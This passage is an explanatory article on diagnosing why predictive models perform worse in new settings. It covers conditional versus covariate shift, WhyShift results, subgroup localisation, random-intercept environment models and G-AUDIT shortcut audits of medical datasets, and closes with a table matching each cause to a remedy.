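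The same calculation can use a model's internal features instead of its inputs. Cai and colleagues used it to examine a method of training models on satellite images that makes the features of old and new images hard to tell apart. The method reduced the loss from covariate shift in the features but increased the loss from conditional shift, so it did no better overall than ordinary training.

### Changed relationships, noise and missing variables

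A conditional-shift term shows that the model makes more errors on similar patients, but not why. In the example, the rise in the error rate among old patients from 20% to 30% has at least three possible explanations.

One reason a model can perform worse at the target is that outcomes there are noisier. Suppose age group is the only input, the model predicts survival for everyone, and 20% of old patients die at the source and 30% at the target. Survival is still the best prediction for an old patient at the target, so refitting the model cannot reduce its error rate.

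The error rate can also rise because the relationship between the predictors and the outcome is different at the target. For example, the model might use a laboratory test that the target's laboratory reports on a different scale. Fitting a model on the target's data could then bring the error rate back to 20%.

Regret distinguishes these two explanations. For old patients at the target, regret is zero if the cause is noise and 10 points if the cause is the new scale.

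The third explanation is a missing variable. Suppose the model's error rate at both hospitals is 15% for patients aged 65 to 80 and 35% for those over 80. At the source, a quarter of the old patients are over 80, so the error rate for old patients is 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 35 = 20%. At the target, three quarters are over 80, so it is 30%. Once the analyst divides old patients into these two groups, the error rate within each group is the same at both hospitals, and the change in mix explains all 12 points.

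Whether a shift counts as conditional therefore depends on which inputs the analyst has. However, adding the missing variable does not always reduce errors. If the error rates are again death rates, survival remains the best prediction for patients over 80, because 65% of them survive. But the model can now estimate their risk of death at 35%, instead of the 20% it estimated for every old patient.

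### How often conditional shift dominates

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to tables of census and traffic data. Their collection of test cases, WhyShift, includes these seven:

| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share from conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
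| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last column shows how well a straight line fits the relationship between source and target accuracy, for 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each. The fit is best in the two cases where covariate shift dominates. Choosing a model by its accuracy in the source environment is therefore less reliable when most of the gap comes from conditional shift. But the fit does not worsen steadily as conditional shift explains more of the gap. The accident data have the worst fit, although conditional shift explains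 only 60% of their gap, compared with 100% for the taxi data.

Where accuracy fell by more than 8 points between two environments, conditional shift explained over half of the fall in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% of it in 70.2%. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, with the fall "primarily attributed" to conditional shift in 80% of pairs. It also gives the number of such pairs as 169, but that is the number of all natural pairs in these settings. The percentages probably describe a smaller group, since neither 87.2% nor 70.2% of 169 is a whole number.

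About one pair in six lies between 50 and 60%, so a different definition of the shared mix could move some of them below 50%, but this would not change the main result. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in 2025), a larger version of the study, covers eight data sets and 172 pairs and still finds that conditional shift is the most common kind. The original authors attribute this to missing features, such as economic and political conditions that differ between places. Their data come from economics and transport, so the proportions may differ in medicine.

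### Locating the affected people

WhyShift also includes a procedure for finding where the relationship between inputs and outcome has changed most:

1. Train a classifier to tell source data from target data, and use it to weight both towards the shared mix.
2. Fit one model to the weighted source data and another to the weighted target data.
3. Calculate the difference between the two models' predictions for each person.
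4. Fit a small decision tree that predicts this difference from the inputs. A branch with a large difference describes an affected group in a few simple rules.

Liu and colleagues applied this method to a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, using data on 20,000 people from California and 4,000 from Puerto Rico. The tree, which shows where two fitted models disagree, selected college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Because the models are fitted, some of their disagreement may be estimation error, especially in small groups.

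The researchers then tried two remedies. In the first, they added 250 people from Puerto Rico to the training data. Choosing them from the affected group raised accuracy more than choosing them at random from the whole territory.

For the second remedy, the researchers guessed that English proficiency mattered, because jobs in the affected group usually require good communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. They added each person's English proficiency from the census records to the inputs, which reduced the fall in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable did not significantly improve predictions for South Dakota, presumably because language differs less between income groups there. A variable that explains one gap may therefore be of little use for another, even when the source environment is the same.

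Both remedies need data from the target. When an analyst has data from only one environment and no recorded attribute explains the errors, an algorithm that infers sub-populations can suggest groups to investigate.

### Holding the inputs fixed

Sometimes the data allow a more direct check. Andrews and colleagues found that random forests and kernel regression sometimes predicted far worse than economic theories for new groups of subjects. This may have been because these flexible methods had learned peculiarities of how one group values lotteries, or because the new subjects had seen different lotteries.

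Of the 30 groups that came from a single study, 29 valued the same 27 lotteries and the other valued 23 of them. Because the inputs were nearly identical, almost any difference between these groups must be conditional shift. When the researchers repeated their analysis on these 30 groups, the forecast intervals for transfer error were indistinguishable across methods, though small differences remained in the two measures that divide by a best achievable error. This suggests that covariate shift caused most of the flexible methods' disadvantage.

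A small example in the paper shows why performance can vary. Suppose one group places a value of $3 on a lottery that pays $10 or nothing with equal chance. Expected utility theory and a decision tree can both fit this value exactly. If a second group values the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. Now suppose a third group places a value of $11 on a different lottery, which has a 10% chance of paying $20 and a 90% chance of paying $10. The tree still predicts $3, because that is the only value in its training data. Expected utility theory predicts a little under $11, because it links the value of one lottery to the value of another.

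The researchers also used facts about the lotteries alone to predict how many times larger the random forest's error would be than cumulative prospect theory's. A constant prediction had a mean squared error of 2.57. Using facts about both the training and test lotteries reduced it to 0.76, and using only the training lotteries reduced it to 0.98. Using only the test lotteries barely reduced it.

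The best single predictor of the forest's error relative to prospect theory's was whether the first prize varied in the training data. When it did not, the forest's error was predicted to be 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times otherwise. The prize did not vary in only 129 of the 1,892 pairs, which is the number that three training groups would produce. A few very narrow training sets may therefore explain much of the forest's poor performance, since a forest cannot learn the effect of a prize that never changes.

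Neither check is conclusive. The 30 groups share a study design as well as a set of lotteries, so they may also have differed less than usual in other ways. The 1,892 pairs are built from only 44 groups, so facts about the lotteries can partly identify a group and therefore act as a proxy for how its members behave. But the results of the two checks agree, and they suggest that it would help to collect a wider range of lotteries, not just more subjects.

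### Environment effects that the inputs leave unexplained

When data come from many environments, a statistical model can estimate how much outcomes still differ between them once the inputs are known. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, use a neural network with a random intercept, a number that shifts all predictions in an environment up or down:

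expected outcome in environment e = g(score(x) + γ_e)

The network computes the score from the inputs, and g converts it to the scale of the outcome, such as a probability. The shifts γ_e follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The method estimates σ² together with the network.

If the model predicts well and the fitted σ is small, little variation between environments remains after accounting for the inputs. A larger σ suggests that hospitals differ in something unrecorded, such as their diagnostic criteria. If σ is 0.5 on the logit scale, a patient with a 20% risk at an average hospital has a 29% risk at a hospital one standard deviation above average and a 13% risk at a hospital one standard deviation below.

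This variance resembles τ², the variance used in meta-analysis, but it describes outcomes rather than the model's performance. It can reveal differences that usable predictive heterogeneity misses. In the earlier example of two hospitals with the same slope but average outcomes 2 units apart, the gain in information was zero even though the intercepts differ.

Slavutsky and Blei show that part of the average risk remains for any model that uses only the inputs. Under log loss, this part is the average information the environment provides about the outcome once the inputs are known. For an unrestricted predictive family, it equals the pooled model's average regret, so a model that also used each patient's environment could remove it.

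The diagnosis works only if a common shift describes the differences reasonably well. In case A from the opening section, the slope is 1 in one environment and −1 in the other, but the intercepts are equal, so the fitted σ would be close to zero even though the relationship reverses. Only the poor predictions would reveal the problem, so σ should be read together with the model's risk. In the example with young and old patients, if the error rates are death rates, a shift that raised the risk for old patients from 20% to 30% would also raise the risk for young patients from 5% to 8%. Describing a rise among old patients alone requires a model in which the effect of age can vary.

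In tests on four sets of molecules, the random-intercept model predicted correctly 77 to 91% of the time, more often than models trained ordinarily or with three methods designed to find stable relationships. These results support using it for prediction, but the tests did not check whether σ identifies the right cause. With only a few environments, σ will also be as uncertain as τ.

### Looking for shortcuts before deployment

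An analyst can also look for likely causes before a performance gap appears. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, which ranks recorded attributes by their potential to act as shortcuts. A shortcut is a pattern that helps a model predict the label in one data set but isn't reliably related to the label elsewhere.

G-AUDIT gives each attribute two scores. Utility measures how strongly the attribute is associated with the label, and detectability measures how well the attribute can be inferred from the model's input. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) introduced both scores for medical images, and G-AUDIT extends them to text and tables.

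These are the results for a set of skin images, ISIC 2019, where the task is to separate malignant from benign lesions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high. Skin colour is fairly easy to detect but carries no information about the label here, while age carries some information but is hard to detect. The year and the original image size score high on both. Drenkow and colleagues had resized and cropped all the images to the same dimensions, so the images must still contain traces of their original size, perhaps because it is related to the camera or clinic. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour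 would have missed these two attributes.

To estimate how much a shortcut could hurt performance, they added an artificial attribute that a model could detect perfectly and varied how informative it was. When it was as informative as the attributes in the skin images, AUC (also called AUROC), a ranking score, fell by about 0.2 in the worst case. This is an estimate for a model that relies on such a shortcut, not a drop observed at a new clinic.

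In two of three tasks that involved identifying stigmatising language in medical notes, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex. But one specialty had only female patients and another had about 95% Black patients, so a model that relied on specialty could still perform differently by sex or race.

The audit produces hypotheses. It covers only recorded attributes, and it cannot show whether an association is a shortcut or a genuine medical relationship. Because it examines the data and not the finished model, an analyst still has to test whether the model uses the attribute.

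### Matching causes to remedies

| Cause | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| More hard cases of a familiar kind | Error rates are stable within groups, but the mix differs | Reweight the existing data |
| Cases rare or absent at the source | Most of the gap comes from unfamiliar inputs | Collect new data on those cases |
| A different overall level of risk | The ranking is good, but predicted risks are too high or too low | Recalibrate |
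| A changed relationship | A model fitted at the target does much better | Fit a local model, or add data from the affected group |
| A missing variable | Adding the variable makes error rates within groups similar | Record the variable and refit |
| More noise | A model fitted at the target does no better | Improve the measurements or report wider uncertainty |

Reweighting helps only if the model can improve on the cases that receive more weight. In the opening example, matching the target's mix would give each old source patient a weight of 3 and each young one a weight of 0.5. If the model already predicts as well as possible for old patients, refitting it with these weights would not improve those predictions. It would also make the estimates less precise, because 1,000 patients with these weights provide about as much information as 500 with equal weights.

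Recalibrating a model takes far fewer outcomes than building a new one, since it may change only one or two numbers. With 400 patients and an event rate near 20%, an analyst can estimate a common shift in risk to within about 0.25 on the logit scale. But a common correction is harmful if the predictions are wrong for only one group. In the Dutch intensive care study, nearly all of the overestimate at the Amsterdam centre came from cardiac surgery patients. Scaling every prediction down to match the overall rate would reduce the average prediction for the other patients from 9.3%, which was about right, to 6.8%. It would also leave the prediction for cardiac patients at more than twice their true rate. A separate correction for cardiac patients would avoid both errors.

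Training methods designed for robustness cannot generally replace a diagnosis of why performance varies. Wang and colleagues compared 45 methods across more than 90,000 configurations and found that the robust ones did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its settings mattered more than the set of shifts a robust method was designed to handle. In WhyShift's income task, using a small amount of labelled data from Puerto Rico to choose those settings substantially improved both robust methods and tree-based models.

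Liu and colleagues warn that focusing data collection on the people for whom a model fails may raise ethical and privacy concerns when those people belong to marginalised groups.
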